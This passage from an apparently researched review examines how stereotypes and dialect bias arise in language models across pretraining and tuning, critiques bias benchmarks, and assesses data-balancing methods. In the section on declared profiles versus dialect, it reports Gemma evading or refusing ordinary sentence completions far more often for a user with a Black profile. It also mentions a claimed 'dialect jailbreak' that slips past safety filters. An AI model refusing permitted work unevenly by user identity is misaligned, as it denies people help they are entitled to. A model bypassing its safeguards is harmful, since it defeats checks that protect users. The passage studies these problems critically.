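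The fine-tuning data doesn't straightforwardly explain the change. In the examples used for OLMo 7B SFT, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, a smaller majority than in Dolma. The answers used to train OLMo 7B Instruct also favoured men, though the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8% versus 20.4%). This kind of training moves a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones, so it could push the model towards women even if both sets mention men more often. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it by changing the answers.

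A newer model, OLMo 3, shows a similar shift. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had it write stories about people with a given job and education. Each stage of tuning made the model more likely to make the person a woman. The fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which the researchers consider too little to explain the change. One set of examples favoured men and the other slightly favoured women, yet both models moved towards women. Counting gendered words in the fine-tuning data therefore predicts the result poorly.

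Tuning didn't remove the differences between jobs. In OLMo 7B Instruct, women's share rose by 52 percentage points for scientists but only 10 for construction workers and 7 for repairers. Construction and repair work therefore stayed mostly male, while computing, which was also strongly associated with men in Dolma, became mostly female.

### How early the preference for stereotypes appears

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, about half of them from ten copies of one small model. They used two sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. For example, "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" is paired with the same sentence about "diligent people". They scored each sentence as follows:

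score = log P(sentence) / length in bytes

Dividing by length keeps shorter sentences from scoring higher merely because they are short. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher, so 50% is supposed to mean no preference.

OLMo 2 1B scored 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs at the start of pretraining and 59.7% at the end. It had reached 58.1% after the first 6.82% of pretraining (130,000 of 1.9 million steps), so 88% of the rise came in that period. Nearly two thirds of the total rise came in the first 0.5% of pretraining.

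That is early only as a share of a very long training run. By step 130,000, OLMo had trained on about 270 billion tokens, almost as many as Pythia 1B did in total (300 billion). Pythia's bias score rose more slowly than OLMo's as a share of training, but at a similar rate per token. Pythia's score had made 73% of its total rise after about 23 billion tokens, and OLMo's 64% after 21 billion. The amount of text a model has trained on may therefore matter more than the share of training it has completed.

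Across OLMo's pretraining checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs bias score rose with the model's score on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with a correlation of 0.90. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model picks up stereotypes as it learns which words tend to appear together. The correlation is weak evidence for this explanation, because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly.

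### Trouble with the benchmarks

The starting scores show that 50% isn't really neutral. The table gives OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs scores before and after pretraining.

| Type of stereotype | Untrained | After pretraining | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 20.7% | 43.2% | +22.5 |
| Sexual orientation | 28.0% | 44.1% | +16.1 |
| Age | 34.1% | 57.1% | +23.1 |
| Race | 52.6% | 59.5% | +6.9 |
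| Gender | 56.9% | 64.7% | +7.8 |
| All pairs | 46.1% | 59.7% | +13.6 |

An untrained model has learned nothing about religion, so it should score about 50%. The untrained Pythia 1B also scored only 27.0%, so the low score is not due to one particular set of random starting weights.

Tokenization may explain this. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so it favours the sentence with fewer tokens for its length. "Christian" is longer than "Jewish", so if each is a single token, the model will favour the sentence about Christians, which CrowS-Pairs would usually count as the less stereotypical one.

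This makes the final scores hard to compare. At 43.2% on religion, the trained model appears to disfavor religious stereotypes, but its religion score rose almost three times as much with training as its gender score. Subtracting the untrained score doesn't properly correct for this, because a trained model no longer assigns all tokens equal probability. A better benchmark would pair sentences with the same length and number of tokens, but the pairs would have to be matched for each model's tokenizer.

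Some categories are also very small. CrowS-Pairs has 111 pairs about religion, and StereoSet has 79. Both benchmarks record which of two prewritten sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and this may differ from what the model writes. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, but the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question.

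### Do word counts predict what the model prefers?

To connect the scores to the training text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of how strongly two words are associated. For each pair of sentences, they calculated:

difference = PMI(group, stereotypical word) − PMI(group, opposite word)

Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" 30 times and "diligent" 10 times, but "lazy" is twice as common as "diligent" in the whole corpus. The difference, log₂(3) − log₂(2) = 0.58, is positive, so a model that follows the corpus should lean towards "lazy".

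They compared these differences with the models' preferences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation, but one appeared by step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks. In OLMo, it lasted through fine-tuning. OLMo's overall CrowS-Pairs score was still below 50% at step 2,000, so the word counts predicted which stereotypes it preferred before it preferred stereotypes overall.

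This correlation is the study's best evidence that associations pass from text to model. The benchmark's uneven starting point can't easily explain it, since the correlation was absent when the starting point was most uneven. But the researchers estimated the counts from samples and compared each model only with its own corpus. If the counts from Pythia's corpus predicted OLMo's preferences equally well, the result would show that models learn common English associations, but not that differences between corpora matter.

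### Ten random seeds and 25 data recipes

In the same study, Yahia and colleagues tested whether those differences matter. They used 25 models with the same design, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different mix of data, or "recipe". For comparison, they used ten smaller Pythia models, all trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the text.

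| | CrowS-Pairs range | CrowS-Pairs standard deviation | StereoSet range | StereoSet standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds, same data | 48.8–52.8% | 1.21 | 56.6–59.5% | 0.84 |
| 25 recipes | 52.0–59.8% | 1.77 | 59.4–63.7% | 1.14 |

Scores varied only a little more between recipes than between random seeds. If seeds affect both kinds of model equally, they would account for about half of the variance between recipes (1.21² / 1.77² = 47% on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84² / 1.14² = 54% on StereoSet). Scores for individual categories are even less stable. Across the ten seeds, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, a difference of 14 pairs out of 72.

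Only one run of each recipe was tested. Random variation alone would often make two runs on the same data differ by up to 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.3 on StereoSet, and many of the reported effects are smaller than that. For example, removing Reddit from Dolma changed the overall score by +0.1 points on CrowS-Pairs and −0.6 on StereoSet. It moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but the race scores in opposite directions.

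Yahia and colleagues also report that removing any of the sources they tested raised the physical appearance score on CrowS-Pairs and the religion score on StereoSet. It seems unlikely that removing computer code would make a model more prejudiced about people's looks. A simpler explanation is that all four reduced versions were compared with the same run on the full corpus, which may have scored low in these two categories by chance. If the five runs differed only by chance, the full-corpus run would have the lowest score in a given category one time in five, or in about three of the 14 categories, and the researchers report two.

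"Bias in, bias out" is therefore too simple a guide to which data to remove. Even without random variation, removing a source full of stereotypes may not help. If the source contains 15 of the corpus's 30 uses of "lazy" near "Italy" and 5 of the 10 uses of "diligent", the ratio of "lazy" to "diligent" stays at three to one after it is removed. Removing a source helps only if it is more skewed than the text that replaces it.

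One set of recipes does show a consistent effect. These recipes start with DCLM-Baseline, a web corpus, and keep only the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated most educational.

| Data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Most educational 10% | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Most educational 3% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

The 7-point fall on CrowS-Pairs is about twice the usual difference between two runs on the same data, and stricter filtering lowered both scores further. This suggests the choice of data can matter a good deal. But the lower scores aren't necessarily an improvement, because a model trained only on educational pages may be worse at judging everyday sentences, which would also move its score towards that of an untrained model.

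Such a filter may also do harm by removing AAE. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of AAE of all the corpora Deas and colleagues examined. A developer who chose a corpus by stereotype scores alone could end up with one that contains almost no AAE.

### Does debiasing have to happen during pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining rather than relying on later tuning. Their main reason is that tuning barely changed the models' preferences. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs just before tuning and 59.7% after it.

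They also looked inside three small models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. They added random noise to the model's representation of the word naming the group, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original representation and measured how much of the preference came back. A representation copied from the tuned model restored the preference in the untuned model about as well as the untuned model's own representation did, and the reverse was also true. Tuning seems to have left this part of the models largely unchanged.

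But these developers tuned their models to follow instructions and give better answers, and the study doesn't test any method designed to remove stereotypes. It shows that ordinary tuning leaves these preferences in place, but other kinds of tuning might still change them. Preferences that a model learns early aren't necessarily permanent either. Researchers could test whether they last by taking a checkpoint from early in pretraining, training it further on different text and seeing whether its preferences change.

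The recipe results also weaken the recommendation. Most changes to the pretraining data had small or inconsistent effects, so intervening at that stage is not guaranteed to work. In their OLMo studies, Thaler and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues also found that how often models wrote about women changed greatly after tuning.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Tuning can change what a model writes while barely changing how it ranks two ready-made sentences. It can also improve answers to test questions without removing stereotypes from longer text. Le Jeune and colleagues note that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, yet each of the 23 models they tested, including Claude, produced at least 20 harmful associations in its stories. To find out whether debiasing worked, a developer should test the kind of text that users will request.

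### The same meaning in another dialect

Dialect allows a different kind of test, because researchers can change the form of a text while keeping its meaning. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle, an Oxford computer scientist who publishes under one name, compared texts in AAE and other dialects with versions in standard American English. The texts included tweets that people had rewritten, output from a program that applies grammatical rules, and 1,200 reasoning problems.

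All eight models solved fewer problems when they were written in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the AAE versions when it could reason step by step. In a test of nine smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by no more than 1.2. The models therefore have more trouble with AAE than with text that merely looks unusual, unless the AAE versions also made some of the problems less clear.

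Tokenization could contribute to the disparity, but token counts are a poor measure of how hard a text is to predict. The AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard versions, or about seven more in a 100-word message. Texts in Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than the standard versions, yet were harder for models to predict than AAE. The rule-based program wrote the Indian and Singaporean texts, so real speakers' writing may differ.

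Elle also points out that the dialects with longer token sequences belong to groups with lower incomes in the United States. This comparison is weak because it covers only six varieties and uses the income of Indian immigrants in the United States for Indian English, although most of its speakers live in India.

To test the tokenizer's role, Elle gave nine models the problems one character at a time. If splitting words into tokens caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

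This suggests that the way a tokenizer splits a question isn't the main cause of wrong answers when the model reads it. The tokenizer may still have caused the gap during training, because all nine models learned from text split in the usual way, and switching to characters afterwards can't undo that. As with personal names, the better test would be to train models on the same text with different tokenizers.

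### What the gradients show

Elle then examined gradients. A text's gradient is the set of changes that training on it would make to a model's parameters. The gradients of two texts have a similarity of 1 if the texts would change the model in the same way, and near 0 if their effects are unrelated.

| Compared with a standard text | Average gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated standard text | 0.57 |
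| The same text with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same text with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same text in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same text in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Two unrelated problems in standard English would therefore change the model in more similar ways than the standard and AAE versions of the same problem would. Elle takes this to mean that dialect text is harder for models to learn from.

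The last row of the table shows that alternating capitals, which don't change a text's meaning, lowered the similarity even more than AAE did. The measure therefore seems to depend mostly on spelling and style. The unrelated texts also came from the same benchmark, so they share its formal wording and question format, which probably makes their gradients more alike. Comparing unrelated AAE texts with each other would help show how much of the similarity comes from sharing a dialect.

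If AAE text produces a different gradient from standard text, the model may learn something from it that it wouldn't learn from standard text. That would be a reason to include more AAE text, so the difference isn't necessarily a disadvantage.

The models' prediction errors are easier to interpret. All nine untuned models had higher prediction error on the AAE problems, by an average of 0.56 in natural-log units. On average, they gave each AAE token a little over half the probability they gave a standard one (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). This gap would be expected if the models were pretrained on little AAE, and counts of open corpora show very little of it. But Elle didn't count AAE in the models' training data or train any models, so the study can't show that the shortage caused the errors. The next step would be to train otherwise identical models on corpora with different amounts of AAE, several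 times each, and see whether the errors fall as the amount rises.

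## Do models react differently to an implicit cue and a stated identity?

Models often react differently to the two, but which one produces more bias varies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans in flattering terms when prompts mentioned race, but judged people who wrote in African American English (AAE) much more negatively. With German dialects, newer models were usually more biased when the prompt named the dialect than when it contained a sample of it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the prompts named a race in one study and a dialect in the other. Tests with real conversations, or with several cues for the same group, have found mostly small effects that can change direction with the cue.

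### How matched guise probing works

In a matched guise experiment, people hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speakers. Since the content is the same, any difference in the ratings reflects attitudes to the dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models.

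They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be' and recorded how probable the model considered various trait words as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. For a trait x and n pairs of tweets, the association score is:

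q(x) = (1/n) × sum over pairs of log [ P(x | AAE version) / P(x | standard version) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after one AAE tweet and 0.2% after its translation. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41. If the probabilities for a second pair are 0.20% and 0.25%, the logarithm is −0.22, and the score, which is the average of the two logarithms, is about 0.09. A positive score means that the model links "lazy" more with AAE than with the translations, though the word may be unlikely after both.

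The team also compared unrelated tweets in the two varieties, so the tweets differed in topic as well as dialect. To test stated identity, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White".

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. The table shows the five traits that three of the models linked most strongly with each cue.

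| Model | "Black" stated | AAE text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The researchers compared these lists with surveys from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 in which Americans chose traits for African Americans. The AAE traits agreed most with the 1933 answers and were even less favourable. But survey respondents were describing a named group, while the model scores rank traits by how much the scores differ between two versions of a tweet. The claim that the models were more negative than any recorded human stereotype therefore compares two different quantities.

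A general bias against dialect or unusual text didn't explain the results. Each of the eight AAE features tested separately, such as habitual "be" and the dropped copula, also evoked the stereotypes.

When the models matched speakers to jobs, they linked standard English with psychologists, professors and economists, and AAE with cooks, soldiers, guards and entertainers. A job's association with AAE explained 19% of the variation in occupational prestige.

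In mock trials, the only evidence was a tweet, unrelated to any crime, that the prompt presented as the defendant's statement. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. The researchers had adjusted for each model's general preference for one verdict, so the gaps between dialects are more meaningful than the rates themselves. The experiment shows that dialect could affect these models' decisions, but not how often it would do so in a real case.

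Larger models were better at predicting AAE text but had stronger stereotypes about its writers. Training on human feedback did little to reduce these stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues took the five traits each model most associated with Black people and with AAE writers, and rated them from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). GPT-3, which had no feedback training, averaged −0.22 for stated race and −1.15 for AAE. GPT-3.5, which did, averaged 1.05 for stated race and −1.03 for AAE. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback taught the model to conceal its racism. A simpler description is that training improved its responses to the word "Black" but not to text that never mentions race.

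### Naming a German dialect

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern. They tested ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-5 Mini, on seven regional varieties: Bavarian, Alemannic, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian, Low German, North Frisian and Saterfrisian. (Many linguists count Low German and the Frisian varieties as separate languages.) They took 50 Wikipedia passages in each variety, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations.

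Every prompt presented two writers. In one condition, the model saw a passage in dialect and the same passage in standard German. In the other, it saw only descriptions of the writers, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

For the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Five fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "illiterate", and five were opposites, such as "scholarly". The score was:

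bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that are opposites − 1

If the dialect writer gets four stereotypical adjectives and one opposite adjective, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means every adjective followed the stereotype, and 0 means there was no pattern.

In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then chose, for example, who should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and who should visit one for farmworkers. Stereotypical choices scored +1 and others −1.

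Nearly all the models described dialect writers as careless, closed-minded, rural, temperamental and uneducated. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 in the association task when the prompt named the dialect and 1.0 when the prompt used the dialect. In the decision task, it scored 0.91 with dialect passages, so about 19 in 20 of its choices followed the stereotype.

Bui and colleagues then compared naming a dialect with using it, for each of the ten models and six traits. In the association task, naming produced significantly more bias in about 31 of the 60 comparisons and less in about 13. In the decision task, it produced more in about 46 and less in about 6. Naming a dialect therefore had the larger effect mainly when the models made decisions.

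As with the forced choices between Chinese regions, these scores measure how consistent the models' preferences were, not how strong. When the researchers scrambled some of the words and letters in the standard passages, the models showed less bias against the scrambled text than against dialect on every trait except friendliness, so bad spelling alone doesn't explain the bias against dialect.

### Why the two studies disagree

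The most important difference between the studies is probably that Hofmann and colleagues stated a race, while Bui and colleagues stated a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, but have probably done much less to stop them from calling Bavarian speakers uneducated.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* checked this by naming AAE itself, asking three models to rate the tweets from the 2024 study on 12 traits. Labelling the dialects widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model when the models saw both versions together, but tended to narrow it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 when they rated each tweet alone. The German result therefore isn't specific to German, though here the models saw the label and the dialect together, whereas Bui and colleagues showed only one at a time.

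The test format also affects the results. Even without labels, DeepSeek-V3's average effect size was 52% larger when it compared two tweets than when it rated them separately. Bui and colleagues always showed the models two writers, while Hofmann and colleagues showed them one text at a time.

Tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced favourable traits for stated race, but not all tuned models do so. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B and measured its associations before and after. The traits it linked with "Black" were unfavourable on average in every version. Unlike the older models, it linked AAE with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits. It linked standard English with neutral ones, and preference training barely changed this pattern.

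The prestige of a dialect may matter separately from its speakers' identity. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences in four varieties and measured the probabilities they assigned to words that describe tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which is used in educated and formal settings, did better than the American standard for tenants but worse for closer relationships.

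Both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality, so nationality alone can't explain the difference in how models treat them. Models also prefer Cairo's Arabic to Upper Egypt's, which is likewise consistent with an effect of prestige. But a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and rewriting a casual tweet in a formal variety may make any writer seem like a better tenant.

The language and the age of the models could also contribute, since Bui and colleagues tested newer models on German passages with English instructions. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same models a race label, a dialect label and a dialect text, alone and in pairs.

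### Habits as clues to religion and caste

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tests implicit cues other than dialect. It adapts the multiple-choice test BBQ and its Indian counterpart, BharatBBQ, by replacing labels such as "Muslim" with cues such as "Person A prays namaz". The researchers collected 140 possible cues from a database of everyday associations, asked 110 people which group each one suggested, and kept the 60 on which people agreed. No cue for race passed, so the test leaves race out.

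Half the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". On these, the eight open-weight models did much worse with implicit clues.

| Average of eight open-weight models | Identity stated | Identity implied |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly answered "unknown" | 87% | 27% |
| Bias score | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The bias score combines how often a model chose a person with how often that choice was stereotypical:

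bias = share of questions on which it chose a person × (2 × stereotypical share of those choices − 1)

Working backwards from the averages, about 69% of the answers the models gave were stereotypical when the prompt stated the identity (0.05 / 0.13 = 0.38) and about 71% when it only implied it (0.31 / 0.73 = 0.42). These rough figures suggest that stating the identity mainly led the models to decline to answer, and hardly changed how stereotypical their answers were when they gave one.

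The open-weight models showed the most implicit bias on caste, with a mean of 0.60 and a range from 0.49 to 0.71. Socioeconomic status came next (0.43), followed by age (0.30), region (0.15) and religion (0.11). Vedula and colleagues call gender the least affected, but if the overall average of 0.31 gives the six axes equal weight, gender must have scored around 0.25, higher than region and religion.

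Several models showed caste bias even when the prompt stated the caste (Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48), so missed implicit cues are only part of the problem. Caste bias was also the hardest to reduce. Adding fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt lowered the average bias score to 0.06 overall, but only to 0.23 for caste. The caste results call for caution, partly because only ten people, all in India, checked the caste clues.

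The three closed models had much lower implicit bias: 0.10 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.09 for GPT-5 mini and 0.03 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 mini and Gemini scored slightly lower on implicit bias than on stated identity. The closed models answered only a small subset of 600 questions, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Implicit bias was again notably high for caste, at 0.23 for Claude and 0.15 for Gemini.

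Some of the clues could reasonably affect an answer in their own right. "Is homeless", for instance, describes poverty itself. The researchers dropped questions with a direct link to a clue, and the open-weight models were at least 93% accurate when neutral details, such as a blue pen, replaced the clues. This control shows that the models reacted to the content of the clues, but not that they first inferred a group from it.

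### Declaring a profile or writing in dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) studied how models treat the user, whereas in the tests described so far they judged other people. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B completed 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, each under six conditions. In three, the user said he was a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no profile and wrote the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

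Qwen never refused. Compared with the White profile, Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the Black profile and 1.8 points less often for the Singaporean one. The profiles differed by a single word, so this is good evidence that the stated identity caused the gap. Gemma refused outright in only 38 of the 1,743 failures. In the rest, it evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

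Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which prompts in AAE and Singlish bypass safety filters, but their counts of evasive answers suggest a different explanation for the AAE result.

| Condition | Evasive answers from Gemma | Approximate share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Black profile, standard English | 630 | 28% |
| No profile, AAE instruction | 116 | 5% |
| No profile, standard English | 95 | 4% |
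| No profile, Singlish instruction | 16 | 1% |

An instruction in African American English led to slightly more evasion than one in standard English. Leaving out the profile caused the difference, and only Singlish did better than plain standard English.

The other effects were tiny. On a measure of similarity to Wikipedia where 1 is a perfect match, the Black profile scored 0.008 below the White one. On a 0-to-1 measure of negative portrayal, AAE raised the score by 0.006 and Singlish by 0.016. These differences are too small to show that dialect speakers get more hostile responses. The researchers wrote only the one-line instruction in dialect, and their AAE line ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") may not resemble what speakers type.

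### Real conversations and competing cues

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real chatbot conversations instead of artificial dialect. The conversations came from 1,396 people who had reported their demographic details. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B each conversation followed by fixed questions whose right answers didn't depend on who was asking. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries.

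In some subjects, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. Each question was tested in so many conversations that even a small difference can be statistically significant. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, but the largest average gap for any group was just over $400. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, and those answers are the easiest to sway.

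The study doesn't show whether the models reacted to how people wrote, what they wrote about or what they said about themselves. Some users may have stated their identity, and many had instructions to discuss their values or a controversial topic. Nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users provide little evidence about African American English.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, AAE, past conversations and stated race as cues on the same questions. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and law to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one cue showed Black users doing better than White users while another showed the reverse, and the difference was too large to be chance.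 An auditor using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but only 9.7% when the prompt was written in AAE. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from AAE, yet AAE changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

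Simpler wording may explain part of that shift. Translating a prompt into AAE lowered its reading grade, a measure based on word and sentence length, and reading grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations. A model's guess about race isn't a reliable record of its internal processing, so OLMo 2 may still have reacted to something associated with race. But a difference between AAE and standard prompts doesn't prove the model identified the user as Black.

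### From the model back to the corpus

The results of these tests fit the idea that models learn attitudes to dialects and groups from text. Barnhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 already had its associations with AAE after pretraining. But the tests can't show which text the associations came from.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the web contains many mocking imitations of AAE, and that developers remove open racism from training data but not this subtler kind. This would explain why GPT-4 reacted so differently to AAE and to the word "Black". But they didn't examine a corpus, and other kinds of text could produce the same scores. Novelists may give dialect to poor or uneducated characters, and people in online forums may correct each other's grammar with contempt. If the association came mainly from fiction, removing mockery would do little to weaken it.

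The high scores for caste are just as hard to trace to a cause. The training text may contain stronger stereotypes about caste than about religion, or developers may have done less to remove caste stereotypes through tuning.

Dialect is harder to count than gendered words near job titles, but researchers could search OLMo 2's public training data for passages in AAE. They could sort these into speakers' own writing, fiction and mockery, and record how the surrounding text describes the speaker. If the traits described around one kind of passage matched the model's associations much better than the others did, that kind would be the first part of the data to change.

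## Does changing the data reduce the disparities?

Changing the data can reduce some disparities, but most of the evidence comes from small models and narrow tests. Balancing mentions of men and women before pretraining has weakened stereotypes in small models. Fine-tuning on pairs of texts that give the same message in two dialects has helped less reliably, and extra pretraining on dialect text has sometimes lowered scores in both the dialect and the standard variety. Language models can generate extra dialect text for training, but it differs from real speech and repeats stereotypes. Many speakers also seem to care more about whether software understands their dialect than whether it uses it.

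### Swapping words to balance a corpus

Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of sentences to a corpus. For every "he is a plumber", a program adds "she is a plumber", so that the job appears equally often with each pronoun. Testing the method takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train a new model for each version of the corpus.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used small models that learn from 100 million words. Training one took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Male words were twice as common as female ones in their corpus. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger, and measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

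Swapping clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotypes. To check whether repetition alone could explain this, the researchers trained another model on a corpus with an equal number of random sentences duplicated. Its language scores fell as much as those of the model trained on swapped text, but its bias fell only slightly, so balancing the genders probably caused most of the improvement. Results were similar with four random seeds, which makes this better evidence than the 25 data recipes, each tested with only one training run.

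CrowS-Pairs favours swapping because most of its sentences come in two versions that differ in the group named, and swapping makes such versions equally common in the corpus. A lower score doesn't show that the model would write fairer stories or judge job applicants more fairly.

Balanced data may also fail if a later stage of training favours one group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment that used pairs of prompts differing only in gender or race. The paper reports that training a model only to give answers that a reward model scored as helpful increased its bias, even though every batch contained both versions of each prompt. The reward model may have scored the answers to the two versions differently, which balancing the prompts can't correct.

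### A swap that changes only one clue

Names and religions are harder to swap than pronouns, because other words in the sentence often point to the same group. Take this invented sentence about a Bengali woman:

"Police questioned Fatima Khatun at her apa's house during Eid."

"Apa" is what Bengali Muslims tend to call an elder sister, and Khatun is a common surname among Muslim women. A program that knows only first names might add this copy:

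"Police questioned Lakshmi Khatun at her apa's house during Eid."

Lakshmi is a Hindu name, but the surname, the kinship term and the festival still suggest a Muslim. Suppose each clue is ten times as common in text about one group as in text about the other, the clues are independent, and the groups are equally common. The odds that the original sentence is about a Muslim are then 10,000 to 1. In the copy, three clues suggest a Muslim and one suggests a Hindu, so the odds are 10 × 10 × 10 / 10, or 100 to 1, which is still a 99% probability that the woman is Muslim.

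The copy also doubles the number of times "police" appears near "Khatun", "apa" and "Eid". The corpus would look balanced in a count of first names, but it now contains more text linking Muslims with the police.

Changing every clue would give the coherent sentence "Police questioned Lakshmi Das at her didi's house during Durga Puja". In real text, though, such changes often make the text false. A news report may give a date that falls during Eid but not Durga Puja, and an article explaining why Muslims fast during Ramadan has no Hindu version.

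Gender swaps have a milder form of this problem. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue that simple swaps ignore social context and can produce text unlike real writing, which may harm a model's general language ability. They added context to make the altered text more like the pretraining data, and report less gender bias without that harm.

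### What TIDE achieved in 2023

TIDE, the Google project that compiled about 15,000 identity terms, was an early large-scale attempt to swap such terms. Klu and Sethi repeated the experiment in which Dixon and colleagues had balanced a toxicity dataset with harmless Wikipedia passages. They compared the effects of adding passages with terms from the original short list, passages with terms from their own longer list, and altered copies of existing comments.

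A program made the copies by replacing each identity term with terms whose word vectors were far from its own. The researchers tried to exclude comments whose toxicity depended on the group named, because a remark that insults one group may not insult another.

The altered copies gave the classifier the smallest differences between groups and its highest AUC scores (the chance that it rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one). Passages chosen with the longer list also reduced these differences, but lowered overall performance. The test sentences came from templates, so the classifier may have improved less on real comments.

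TIDE's list leaves out personal names and words such as "mosque" and "temple". A program using it could therefore turn "Muslims leaving the mosque" into "Hindus leaving the mosque", the same mistake as in the Bengali example.

### Fine-tuning on two versions of a tweet

For dialect, researchers can pair a tweet in African American English (AAE) with a translation into the standard variety and train a model to treat the two alike. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had the model rate the standard version of each tweet on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, then fine-tuned it to give both versions those ratings. They chose the standard version's ratings because these were less negative, but that choice also makes the standard variety the reference point.

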